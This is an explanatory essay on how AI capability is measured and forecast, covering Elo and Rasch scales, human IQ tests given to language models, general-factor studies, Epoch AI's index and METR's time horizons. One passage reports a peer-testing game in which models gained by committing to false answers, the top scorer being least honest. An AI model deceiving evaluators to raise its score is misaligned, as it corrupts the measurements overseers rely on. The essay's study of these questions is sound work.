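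The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts an argument for extrapolating IQ anyway. The writer Sarah Constantin noted that the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, a sceptic about superintelligence, has defended the general factor of intelligence as statistically sound. The factor also correlates with physical traits such as the thickness of the cortex, so perhaps it measures something that would still make sense beyond the human range. This argument seems reasonable for somewhat abler people, who would also have a cortex, but it is much weaker for an AI, because those correlations describe differences between human brains.

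### Ratings from contests

The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, needs no norming sample. It rates players by their results against each other. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score for A is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. If A is 400 points ahead, the exponent is −1 and the expected score is 1/1.1, or .91, so A should collect about 91 points from 100 games. With a lead of 800 points, A should collect 99. After each game, A's rating changes by $K(S - E_A)$, where $S$ is the actual score and $K$ sets how fast ratings move. If $K$ is 20, the player with a 400-point lead gains 1.8 points for a win and loses 18 for a defeat. A newcomer who keeps winning therefore climbs until the formula predicts its results.

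Human chess ratings start at around 800 for beginners, according to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, and the former world champion Magnus Carlsen peaked at 2,882. The strongest chess programs are rated around 3,600. Taken at face value, that gap means Carlsen at his peak would score between one and two points in 100 games against one of them.

But engines get their ratings mostly from games against other engines, and the formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every engine's rating would leave all the predictions about their games unchanged. Engines have to play people to connect the engine scale to the human one, and if an engine wins all 100 games, the result fits a gap of 1,000 points about as well as a gap of 2,000. A ladder of weaker engines, each a little better than the last, would give closer games, but the errors would build up. If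 each of nine steps has an independent error of 20 points, the total error is about 60.

The ladder also depends on results being consistent. Princeton CITP's post *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) gives 64 per cent as the expected score for a lead of 100 points. If A scores 64 per cent against B, and B scores 64 per cent against C, the formula implies that A will score 76 per cent against C. But engines and people make different kinds of mistakes, so A might not.

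Chess also limits how high the scale can go. White has a small advantage from moving first. An engine that could always draw with White would score at least 25 per cent against a perfect player, even if it lost every game with Black. A 25 per cent score corresponds to a gap of 191 points in the formula, so no player could be rated more than 191 points above that engine. Organisers can reduce draws by starting games from lopsided positions, but the ratings then depend on which positions they choose.

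### Harder questions

Test designers can also extend a written test upwards by adding harder questions. The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, keeps the old and new questions on one scale. It is the ability curve from item response theory with the same steepness for every question. If $P$ is the chance that someone of ability $\theta$ solves a question of difficulty $b$, then

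$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta - b$$

When two people answer the same question, subtracting one person's equation from the other's cancels $b$ and leaves the difference between their abilities. So easy and hard questions should give the same difference.

Suppose the hardest questions on a test have difficulty 2, the most able people have ability 3, and an AI has ability 6. The AI solves 98 per cent of the hardest questions, and a better system with ability 7 would solve 99 per cent, so the test barely separates them. The designers add questions of difficulty 5. The most able people solve 12 per cent of these, which is enough to establish how hard they are. The AI solves 73 per cent, which implies an ability of 6. Questions of difficulty 8 are too hard for people, but the AI solves 12 per cent of them, so the designers can use its results to establish how hard these questions are and then use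 them to test its successors.

The Rasch model and the Elo formula describe the same curve in different units, with one Rasch unit equal to about 174 Elo points. *AGI-Elo* (2025) uses this to rate AI models and test questions together, treating each question as an opponent.

Somebody still has to write the harder questions and know the answers. Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *How to measure intelligence beyond human scale*, tried to do without human examiners by having AI models test each other. One model writes a yes-or-no question and commits to an answer, and the others state how confident they are in each answer. The writer scores higher when the others disagree, and the others score higher when their confidence matches the writer's answer. In ten games between eleven models, their scores correlated .94 with their average results on existing benchmarks, though with wide margins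 of error.

The answer a model commits to doesn't have to be true. In the version where models wrote short programs, false commitments earned 2.4 times as much as honest ones, and the top scorer, GPT 5.5, was also the least honest. One model posed the question of whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to "no". A contest like this can still distinguish between models when people can no longer follow the questions, but it partly rewards deceiving opponents and guessing when they are lying. A forecaster who wants to know how well a model designs bridges would have to find out how much of its score came from those skills.

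Extending a scale also doesn't establish how much ability one unit represents. Princeton CITP describes an alternative to Elo that exponentiates each rating, so that results depend on the ratio between two ratings instead of the difference. An engine 800 Elo points ahead of a person has 100 times the person's rating on one version of this scale, and both scales predict the same results. Engines with Elo ratings of 2,800, 3,200 and 3,600 are equally spaced, but on the exponentiated scale each rating is ten times the one before. Game results can't show which scale is correct, so a claim that an AI is "twice as intelligent" as a person needs some other basis.

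A rating also doesn't measure anything outside the contest. Yudkowsky objected to chess as a measure of intelligence because taking the opponent's queen off the board by hand is illegal in chess but may be a creative solution in real life. A chess engine can be rated 700 points above Carlsen and still be unable to do an everyday task such as booking a taxi. Since no person has a rating that high, only data from AI systems could show how such ratings relate to performance on other tasks.

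## Does a test score mean the same for an AI as for a person?

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on its language model GPT-4 listed the model's results on American entrance exams, including the SAT, beside those of human candidates. Language models have also taken IQ tests, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2024 study in which models scored above the human average. Decades of data link people's scores on such tests to how they do in school and at work. A forecaster can apply those data to an AI only if the test measures the same thing in the AI as it does in people.

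### The answer key

Suppose two groups take a 40-question reasoning test, and the second group sees the answer key the night before. Anna, from the first group, and Ben, from the second, both get 32 right, Anna because she reasons well and Ben because he has a good memory for lists. An employer with a new kind of problem to solve should still prefer Anna.

Psychologists say that a test has measurement invariance if people with the same amount of a trait have the same chance of getting any given score, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use a definition that the psychometrician Meredith gave in 1993:

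$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\ k) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

Here $X$ is the test score, $\xi$ is the amount of the trait, $k$ is the group and $F$ is the distribution of scores. Once a forecaster knows how much of the trait someone has, learning their group shouldn't change the predicted score.

Researchers usually check this with a straight-line model:

$$X = \alpha + \lambda \xi + \varepsilon$$

In this model, $\alpha$ is the expected score of someone with an average amount of the trait, $\lambda$ is the number of extra marks for each standard deviation above average, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. If $\alpha$ is 20 and $\lambda$ is 6 for people who haven't seen the key, then Anna, who is two standard deviations above average at reasoning, should get 32. In the group with the key, $\alpha$ might be 32 and $\lambda$ zero, because people who reason badly do as well as people who reason well.

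Other failures are less serious. If a clumsy translation lowered every French reader's score by three marks, $\alpha$ would fall to 17 but $\lambda$ would still be 6. The scores would rank French readers correctly among themselves, and would be misleading only in comparisons with English readers.

Taking the same exam twice affects people's scores much as seeing the answer key would. The psychologists Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad compared first and second attempts at a medical school admissions exam. First-attempt scores correlated with intelligence but not with memory. On the second attempt, the correlation with intelligence fell and the correlation with memory rose a great deal. Only the first scores predicted the students' grade averages three years later.

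### IQ tests given to language models

A language model may have seen a test and its answers in its training data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) cites studies in which rewording a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically changed models' results. A child who can work out how many apples Tom has left can do the same for Priya, so a model that does worse after such a change was probably relying partly on the original wording.

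The psychologist Douglas Detterman suggested a stricter test in 2011, after IBM's program Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Experts on human intelligence would write a new set of IQ tests, and the program would have to take them with only the methods it already had. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, think that today's models may partly meet this condition, since developers know they shouldn't train on the tests they will use. That seems generous, because a developer who means to keep test questions out of the training data may still miss copies posted in forums and study guides.

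The format of the questions can also change what a test measures. Many IQ tests include matrix puzzles, in which the test-taker sees a grid of shapes with one missing and picks the shape that completes the pattern. To give such a puzzle to a model that reads only text, someone has to describe the grid, for example as "one black circle, two black circles, three black circles". Whoever writes that description decides that number, colour and shape matter and that the exact position of the circles doesn't. A person looking at the grid has to work this out themselves.

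One online writer on intelligence research typed out 26 matrix puzzles and gave them fifty times to Claude 3 Opus, a model that Anthropic released in 2024. The writer planned to run a formal check of measurement invariance, but Claude gave nearly the same answers every time. The check compares how scores vary within each group, and fifty runs of one model are more like one person taking a test fifty times than fifty people taking it once.

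The writer therefore looked at which questions were hard. Four groups of people with different amounts of training in such puzzles tended to get the same questions right, but Claude's successes didn't follow that pattern. To check whether the typed format caused the difference, the writer gave the same questions to 36 volunteers. Their results resembled those of the other people but not Claude's, with which they had a correlation of −.08. With only 26 questions, the standard error of that correlation is about .2, so the data don't rule out a modest similarity, and newer models may be different. The usual statistical models of test-taking, including the Rasch model, assume that a question has one difficulty for everybody. If different questions are hard for Claude than for people, the same total score can't represent the same ability in both.

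A model can also do too well for its score to mean much. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025), which applies a framework for human intelligence to AI, reports that eight models all got full marks on a 50-question test of knowledge. It puts the odds of this happening by chance at one in 10¹²⁰ and concludes that human tests can't measure machines. But the calculation treats every answer as a coin toss, so it shows only that the models weren't guessing. The test was probably too easy for them, and their identical scores can't be used to rank them.

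Personality questionnaires provide the best evidence so far that a human test can measure something different in an AI. For *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave personality and risk-taking tests to 56 language models and compared their results with those of large human samples. Between 81 and 90 per cent of the variation between models came from a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale, or to choose the option with a particular label, regardless of the question. Among people, the figure was 9 to 16 per cent.

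This habit can make a model's personality look ordinary. Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5 both to "I am talkative" and to "I am usually quiet". The second statement is scored in reverse, so its 4 becomes a 2, and the average is 3. Sühr and colleagues note that human averages on one such questionnaire lie between 2.89 and 3.66. The model therefore looks about as sociable as most people, even though its answers contradict each other.

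Even if a model's score is genuine, the model may lack other qualities that people with that score usually have. Someone who has passed the bar exam almost certainly knows not to cite an imaginary case, even though the exam doesn't need to test this. Sühr and colleagues point to three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI had made up. They conclude that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests specifically for AI. That seems too strong if it covers every use, because a law exam does show whether a model can answer that kind of law question, which is what some buyers want to know. But they are right that the other things we can infer about a person from a pass don't automatically apply to a model.

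### Do AI models have a general factor of their own?

Correlations between abilities in people may not hold for AI models, but the models could have correlations of their own. If models that are better at law questions also tend to be better at arithmetic and programming, a forecaster could use a general factor of AI ability without relying on human data.

For the 2024 version of their study, Ilić and Gignac collected the results of 591 language models on 12 tests from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The subjects included arithmetic, common sense, history, law and medicine. All the tests correlated positively with one another, at .73 on average, compared with .45 to .50 for typical tests of people. A general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in people.

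Part of that difference comes from the tests. Some had thousands of questions, which makes scores very reliable but would tire and bore a person. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation fell to .63. All the tests also used words, and none measured spatial ability, memory span or speed. But the verbal parts of a well-known human IQ test correlate with each other at only .55 to .60, so the pattern seems at least as strong in the models as in people.

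Ilić and Gignac expected to find four narrower abilities beneath the general factor but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading. They also left open whether the general factor represents intelligence or achievement. A student who had crammed for every subject would also do well on all 12 tests, but might do badly on a thirteenth unlike the others.

Later studies have found much the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing AI systems, and found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance. It also offers a possible explanation, that many benchmarks measure the same thing. The research organisation Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of .73 between their rankings of models. The median was .79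 for benchmarks in the same category and still .68 for those in different categories. That is some evidence against the idea that the benchmarks are all alike, at least if the categories differ as much as their names suggest.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied the method that Clearer Thinking used on people to AI models, using only benchmarks created since 2023. The first component, general capability, had positive weights on all the main benchmarks and captured about half the variance. Models scored high on a second component if they were good at operating computers and completing office tasks but bad at interpreting videos and at very advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness".

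The second component is only about as large as random numbers would produce, so it may be due to chance. Many models had not taken every benchmark, and Epoch AI filled in each gap using the five most similar models, which may have strengthened existing patterns. But Claudiness fits what Anthropic says it is trying to build, which makes it more believable than the statistics alone would.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, models have a single underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, programming, mathematics and vision are separate abilities, and models get better at all of them because customers want all of them and developers pay for the work. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds unless a developer put all its effort into one skill. The other skills would then improve as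 well in the deep world, but not in the contingent one. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models weren't exceptional at mathematics.

### Copies, release dates and size

Many of the models on public lists are not independent. Sühr and colleagues counted about 4,500 models on one Hugging Face leaderboard, many of them modified versions of a few originals. Suppose that arithmetic and history are unrelated abilities in AI, and we test three original models along with a hundred slightly altered copies of each. The sample contains 303 models but little more information than three would provide. With three cases, the correlation between two unrelated abilities will be above .7 or below −.7 about half the time, and the copies make this chance correlation look well supported.

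Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed 85 per cent of them to limit duplication. In the strictest round, they treated two models of the same size as duplicates if changing 20 characters or fewer would turn one name into the other. The results hardly changed between samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, which suggests that obvious copies weren't producing the general factor. But names are a poor guide to ancestry, because two developers can start from the same original and give their versions completely different names.

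Progress over time can also create correlations. In a school with pupils aged five to sixteen, those with bigger feet know more words because feet and vocabularies both grow with age. Models similarly improve from year to year. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years show higher correlations because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

Krakauer (2026) measured how much this matters in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. A model's release date alone accounted for between 47 and 72 per cent of the variance in its score, depending on the benchmark. If the date accounts for 60 per cent on each of two benchmarks, their scores will correlate at .60 even if nothing else connects them. Krakauer then subtracted the trend, leaving how far each model scored above or below what its release date predicted. Among 19 models on five benchmarks, the average correlation fell from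 .82 to .71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent. So release dates inflated the general factor, but most of it remained without them. A model that scored above the trend in mathematics usually did so in programming too.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 per cent over the next six months, and 64 per cent after that. He warns that the samples are tiny, with only four models in the last one. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variance even in random numbers, and usually much more. The leading models had also come close to full marks on some of these benchmarks, which weakens correlations, as an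 easy test does among very able people. These data therefore can't establish that specialisation is weakening the general factor, though Krakauer may be right that it is.

The general factor may also mostly reflect size. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of .54 between an AI model's score on the general factor and its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for size. When he built a statistical model in which size influences several separate abilities and those abilities determine the benchmark scores, the dominant factor disappeared. His model also predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than methods based on size trends and a few combined scores.

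If Kearns is right, a forecaster can still expect a larger model to be better at most things, but the general factor adds little to a prediction based on the model's size. The factor would also be a poor predictor for models that developers improve by other means, such as extra training on one subject. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, has 1,763 questions in its law category and 303 in chemistry. If a model scores 60 per cent in both and extra training raises its law score to 80 per cent, its score across all the questions in both subjects rises to 77 per cent. The same improvement in chemistry would raise it only to 63 per cent. Sühr and colleagues use this imbalance to argue that measurement invariance can fail even between two AI models, since a higher total may reflect general improvement in one model and extra training in law in another.

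### Can minds be ranked on a single line?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject any linear ranking of minds. They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines abilities and failures in ways that people rarely do, and they argue that its odd mistakes therefore don't show a lack of general ability. In one of their examples, researchers make a program that normally recognises objects well mislabel a picture by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. A 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues found that such programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, which counts against critics' conclusion that the programs had never learned what the objects were. People make mistakes too when they see optical illusions, and we don't take that as proof that they lack general intelligence.

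They refuse to infer broad ability from an AI's IQ score. This is more convincing when comparing AI models with people than when comparing the models with each other, where one test is more informative than they suggest. With a correlation of .73 between two tests, and assuming scores follow a bell curve, the model that does better on one test will also do better on the other in about 76 per cent of pairs. Among people, the person with the higher IQ also has the higher level of education in 69 per cent of pairs.

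In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kelly (2017) says that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, and a calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, because each is good at different things. Kelly expects AI to add many new kinds of mind, each better than people in some respects and worse in others.

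His examples show that many pairs of minds have no clear order. But if one system is better than another at every task anyone cares about, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. "Smarter than humans" could mean better in this sense, which is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Kelly thinks no such system will exist, because engineers always face trade-offs and a machine that does everything can't beat specialised ones. That is a good argument about two machines with the same resources, but a much larger general system may still beat a small specialised one. Epoch AI notes that models trained on ordinary web text have already overtaken specialised programs at many language tasks.

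An essay on an internet forum, written when GPT-4 was new, argued that AI has nothing like an IQ. Its author thought that if AI had a general factor of intelligence, researchers could predict a model's other abilities by testing it on a few tasks. Instead, abilities appeared in an unexpected order, and each new model often surprised researchers. Computers mastered chess long before they could hold a conversation, and later models wrote rhyming poems but couldn't count the letter "i" in "inconspicuous".

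Critics replied that the essay's standard for AI was far stricter than the one anyone applies to people. A person's IQ doesn't predict every skill either, and a general factor only requires that being better at one task goes with being better at many others. GPT-4 was better than its predecessor at many tasks, as one would expect if there were a general factor. Such a factor could also exist even if researchers haven't learned to use it.

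The critics are right about the correlations, but correlations don't show the order in which abilities arrive. Suppose three successive models score 60, 75 and 90 on essays and 5, 15 and 25 on counting letters. The scores are perfectly correlated, yet the third model writes better than most adults and counts worse than a small child. In the straight-line model, $\lambda$ can be positive for both tasks while $\alpha$ is very different from its value in people. A general factor among AI models can therefore support the claim that one model is more able than another, but not that a model is as able as a person with an IQ of 130.

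The order matters for safety because some people expect a warning before AI becomes very dangerous. They assume that models that can only help criminals with small break-ins will come before a model that can take over a country's computer networks. The essay attributes this expectation to belief in an "AI IQ". One critic pointed out that a strong general factor should make people less confident of a warning, because the skills needed for small and large attacks might then improve together. The time between the two depends on how much harder the large attack is for an AI, and how much harder it is for human hackers may be a poor guide to that.

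## How well do capability indices predict what later models can do?

If AI models have a general factor, forecasters can use it to rank today's models. To forecast next year's models, they also need a scale that covers models released years apart, and a trend along that scale. Two such scales get most of the attention. Epoch AI's capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, publishes time horizons, which describe a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI forecasts, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

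### Fitting the Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years. The best models would now get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, while a model from 2019 would score zero on the very hard mathematics problems in FrontierMath. To cover the whole range, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assumed that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ follows the same kind of curve as in item response theory:

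$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b))$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is the slope of the curve. The curve again passes through 50 per cent where capability equals difficulty.

The method relies on models that have been tested on several benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and an older model scores 88 per cent on the easy one and 27 per cent on the hard one. On the curve, those scores put the model 2 units above the easy benchmark and 1 unit below the hard one, so the benchmarks are 3 units apart. A newer model has been tested only on the hard benchmark and scored 50 per cent, which puts it level with that benchmark. It must therefore be 1 unit better than the older model, and the formula predicts that it would score 95 per cent on the easy benchmark.

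Real results never agree this exactly. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models, about a fifth of all possible pairings of model and benchmark. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts these values to minimise the squared errors in the predicted scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values. The fitted curves accounted for 86 per cent of the variance in scores.

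As with Elo ratings, only the differences affect the predictions, so researchers have to choose the scale's starting point and unit size. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI, explains that the published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5's score is 66 per cent higher than GPT-4's on the researchers' own scale (2.65 against 1.60), but 19 per cent higher on the published index (150.0 against 125.8). Neither percentage is meaningful, because neither scale has a true zero.

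The differences between models are more meaningful, but they depend partly on the shape of the curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 per cent, and it fitted equally well, so the data don't show which is right. Going from 85 to 95 per cent takes as much extra capability as going from 50 to 60 on the straight line, but three times as much on the curve. The choice probably makes little difference for models tested on many benchmarks of varied difficulty.

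### From success rates to a time horizon

METR's scale uses an easily understood unit, the time a task takes a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, for the original version, described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours.

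The researchers paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and timed them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of 30, 60 and 120 minutes give a length of 60. Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times. Finally, the researchers fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

$$P = \sigma(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t))$$

Here $t$ is the task's length, $\beta$ sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. If a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and $\beta$ is 0.6, it should complete 77 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 23 per cent of four-hour tasks. It should reach 80 per cent only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less. This fivefold gap is typical. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80 per cent success were four to six times shorter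 than those at 50 per cent.

A horizon of one hour doesn't mean that a model can replace a professional for an hour. A task's measured length depends on who does it. On a small set of real jobs from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, so a one-hour task for a maintainer could be a full day's work for a contractor. Also, only 286 of the professionals' 558 attempts at the two sets of longer tasks succeeded, and the failed attempts don't count towards a task's length.

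In the table METR published in January 2026, GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 has a horizon of 214 minutes, 61 times as long.

### Two graphs of the same progress

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, Epoch AI's index rose by 24 points and METR's horizon grew 61-fold. Progress looks steady on a graph of the index but explosive on a graph of the horizon in minutes. A 2026 internet forum essay argued that the two graphs show the same trend on differently scaled axes.

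The arithmetic supports this. Ho and colleagues found that they could convert capability on their scale into a time horizon in minutes with the formula

$$h = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

The formula predicts a horizon of 3.8 minutes for GPT-4, which has a capability of 1.60, and 181 minutes for GPT-5, which has a capability of 2.65. This is 48-fold growth, fairly close to the 61-fold growth that METR measured. The measured growth amounts to 5.9 doublings, so each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about four points on the published index. Over the whole set of models, the formula accounted for 85 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62 per cent for formulas based on a single benchmark.

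The two scales agree partly because their equations have the same form. Replacing $C$ with $\log h$ and $D$ with $\log t$ turns Epoch AI's equation into METR's. METR also assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the logarithm of the time it takes a person.

The essay suggested that this logarithm reflects how people work, because each step up in difficulty multiplies the time a person needs by a fixed factor. A schoolchild might need a minute for a long multiplication, but months of study before attempting a question from a doctoral exam. If that is right, the horizon of a model that improves at a steady rate will grow exponentially. The essay also pointed out that if minutes measured ability directly, the 426-minute gain from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Claude Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which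 is hard to believe.

The essay is right that neither graph can establish whether "true" ability is growing steadily or explosively. But the relationship between human time and AI difficulty is an observation that could have turned out differently. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked it with data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced METR's straight line with a curve that could take any shape as long as it never fell. Difficulty rose with the logarithm of human time for most task lengths, but half-hour tasks were only slightly harder for AI models than two-minute tasks. The new curve was also better than METR's line at predicting results that Nguyen and Fithian had held back.

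This affects how impressive the 61-fold growth from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is. Of the 5.9 doublings, 3.1 were below 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely harder. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The choice of scale doesn't matter for predicting whether a model will complete a particular four-hour task, because an index score and the horizon calculated from it give the same probability. It does matter for claims that progress is speeding up. Both scales show faster progress since 2024, but the essay gave a reason to doubt the common view that one confirms the other. Around 2024, developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and many new benchmarks in mathematics and programming appeared at about the same time. METR's tasks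 also come from different collections, and progress appears to speed up roughly where the shortest tasks give way to longer ones. If the newer tests separate reasoning models more sharply than the older tests separated earlier models, both graphs would bend upwards even if ability had grown at a constant rate. This explanation isn't established, but the possibility makes the agreement between the two scales weaker evidence of a real acceleration.

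### How the extrapolations turned out

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025, and every 143 days among models from 2024 alone. They also measured a horizon of 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. Extrapolating from o3 at the long-run rate would have given a horizon of about five hours by February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The faster rate would have given a little under eight hours. METR estimated about twelve hours for Opus 4.6. It had added longer tasks in the meantime, so the comparison isn't exact, but both rates seem to have been too slow.

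The doubling time kept changing. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated it with a larger set of tasks. The estimate was 196 days for the whole period since 2019, the same as the old tasks gave for the same models, but 89 days for the period since 2024. A horizon grows about 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. The same data can therefore support very different forecasts, depending on which years the forecaster extrapolates from.

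Ho and colleagues tested their forecasting method by extending the trend in the index using only data up to September 2024. The forecast for the following year was slightly too low. They had chosen that starting date because it was difficult, falling just before the first reasoning models. In the full data, they found that the yearly gain had roughly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units. But their method for detecting such changes also reported an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulated histories that contained none.

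A model's result can also match the trend but be only weak evidence that the forecast was accurate. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, and judged this to be on trend. The uncertainty range was 75 to 350 minutes, more than two doublings. If horizons double every four months, a forecast could have been several months early or late and still fallen within that range.

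Forecasts for specific fields have also been too low. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported results on its cyber-security tasks that were above the trend from earlier models. In November, METR published a report on Anthropic after examining the company's internal data for eleven weeks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, on the company's own index of benchmarks (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have predicted only about half that progress. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement. Outsiders can't examine the case properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

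By contrast, the technology writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that these trends badly overstate what AI can do in real research. He cites OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of task that the AI completed successfully 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's graph had predicted. Data from actual work are valuable, but they are biased too, because employees tend to give a better model harder work. The success rate at a given length can therefore stay flat even while the model improves. Naam is more convincing when he says that benchmarks favour tasks with a clear right answer. Kwa and colleagues had already found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, such as those where the situation changes during the work. In their data, though, performance improved about as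 fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones.

Forecasts that reach further ahead disagree even more. Kwa and colleagues expected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Nine months later, Ho and colleagues projected that their index would reach about 4.4 units by October 2028, which their formula converts to a horizon of about 1,900 hours, close to a year of full-time work. Both groups extended a straight line through past results and called their extrapolations naive.

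The existing tasks can't be used to check either line for much longer. An estimate of a model's horizon is reliable only if the test includes enough tasks that the model fails. By February 2026, METR (2026) was describing even its enlarged task set as nearly saturated, and METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, treats estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. An early version of Claude Mythos reached that limit in the spring.

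### Tests of a new kind

Besides extending a trend, forecasters can use a model's results on familiar tests to predict how it will do on an unfamiliar one. The ARC-AGI tests show that such predictions can be badly wrong. In the first version, the test-taker sees a few grids of coloured squares before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 per cent. The third version, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, puts the test-taker in small interactive worlds without explaining the rules. People can solve all of them, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.37 per cent.

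Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent. A forecaster relying on the first test would have greatly overestimated AI models in March, and might then have greatly underestimated them by September if they had relied on the March result. Very low scores are a poor basis for forecasts because the curve relating capability to score is almost flat at the bottom. Three models equally far apart in capability could score 0.4, 6 and 50 per cent on the same benchmark. Ho and colleagues think their index overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, since hardly any model has done well on them yet.

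The score of 62.7 per cent also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It came from the standard harness that the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on a different harness, with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view. A forecaster therefore has to predict the surrounding software as well as the model.

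METR's latest tests suggest that progress on checkable tasks may not carry over fully to tasks that need judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report on models' ability to help with AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and describe these capabilities in the full title as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on programming and mathematics by rewarding correct answers, which a computer can check. Rewarding a good choice of research topic is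 much harder, because nobody may know for years whether the choice was good. If that explains the gap, a rising index would be a better guide to performance on the next programming test than to a model's judgement.

### Training compute and task demands

The case for prediction is stronger when later models resemble earlier ones. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed observational scaling laws, using published results from existing models instead of training new ones. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, a few components explain much of the variation in benchmark scores, and within a family of models each component rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, the amount of calculation used in training.

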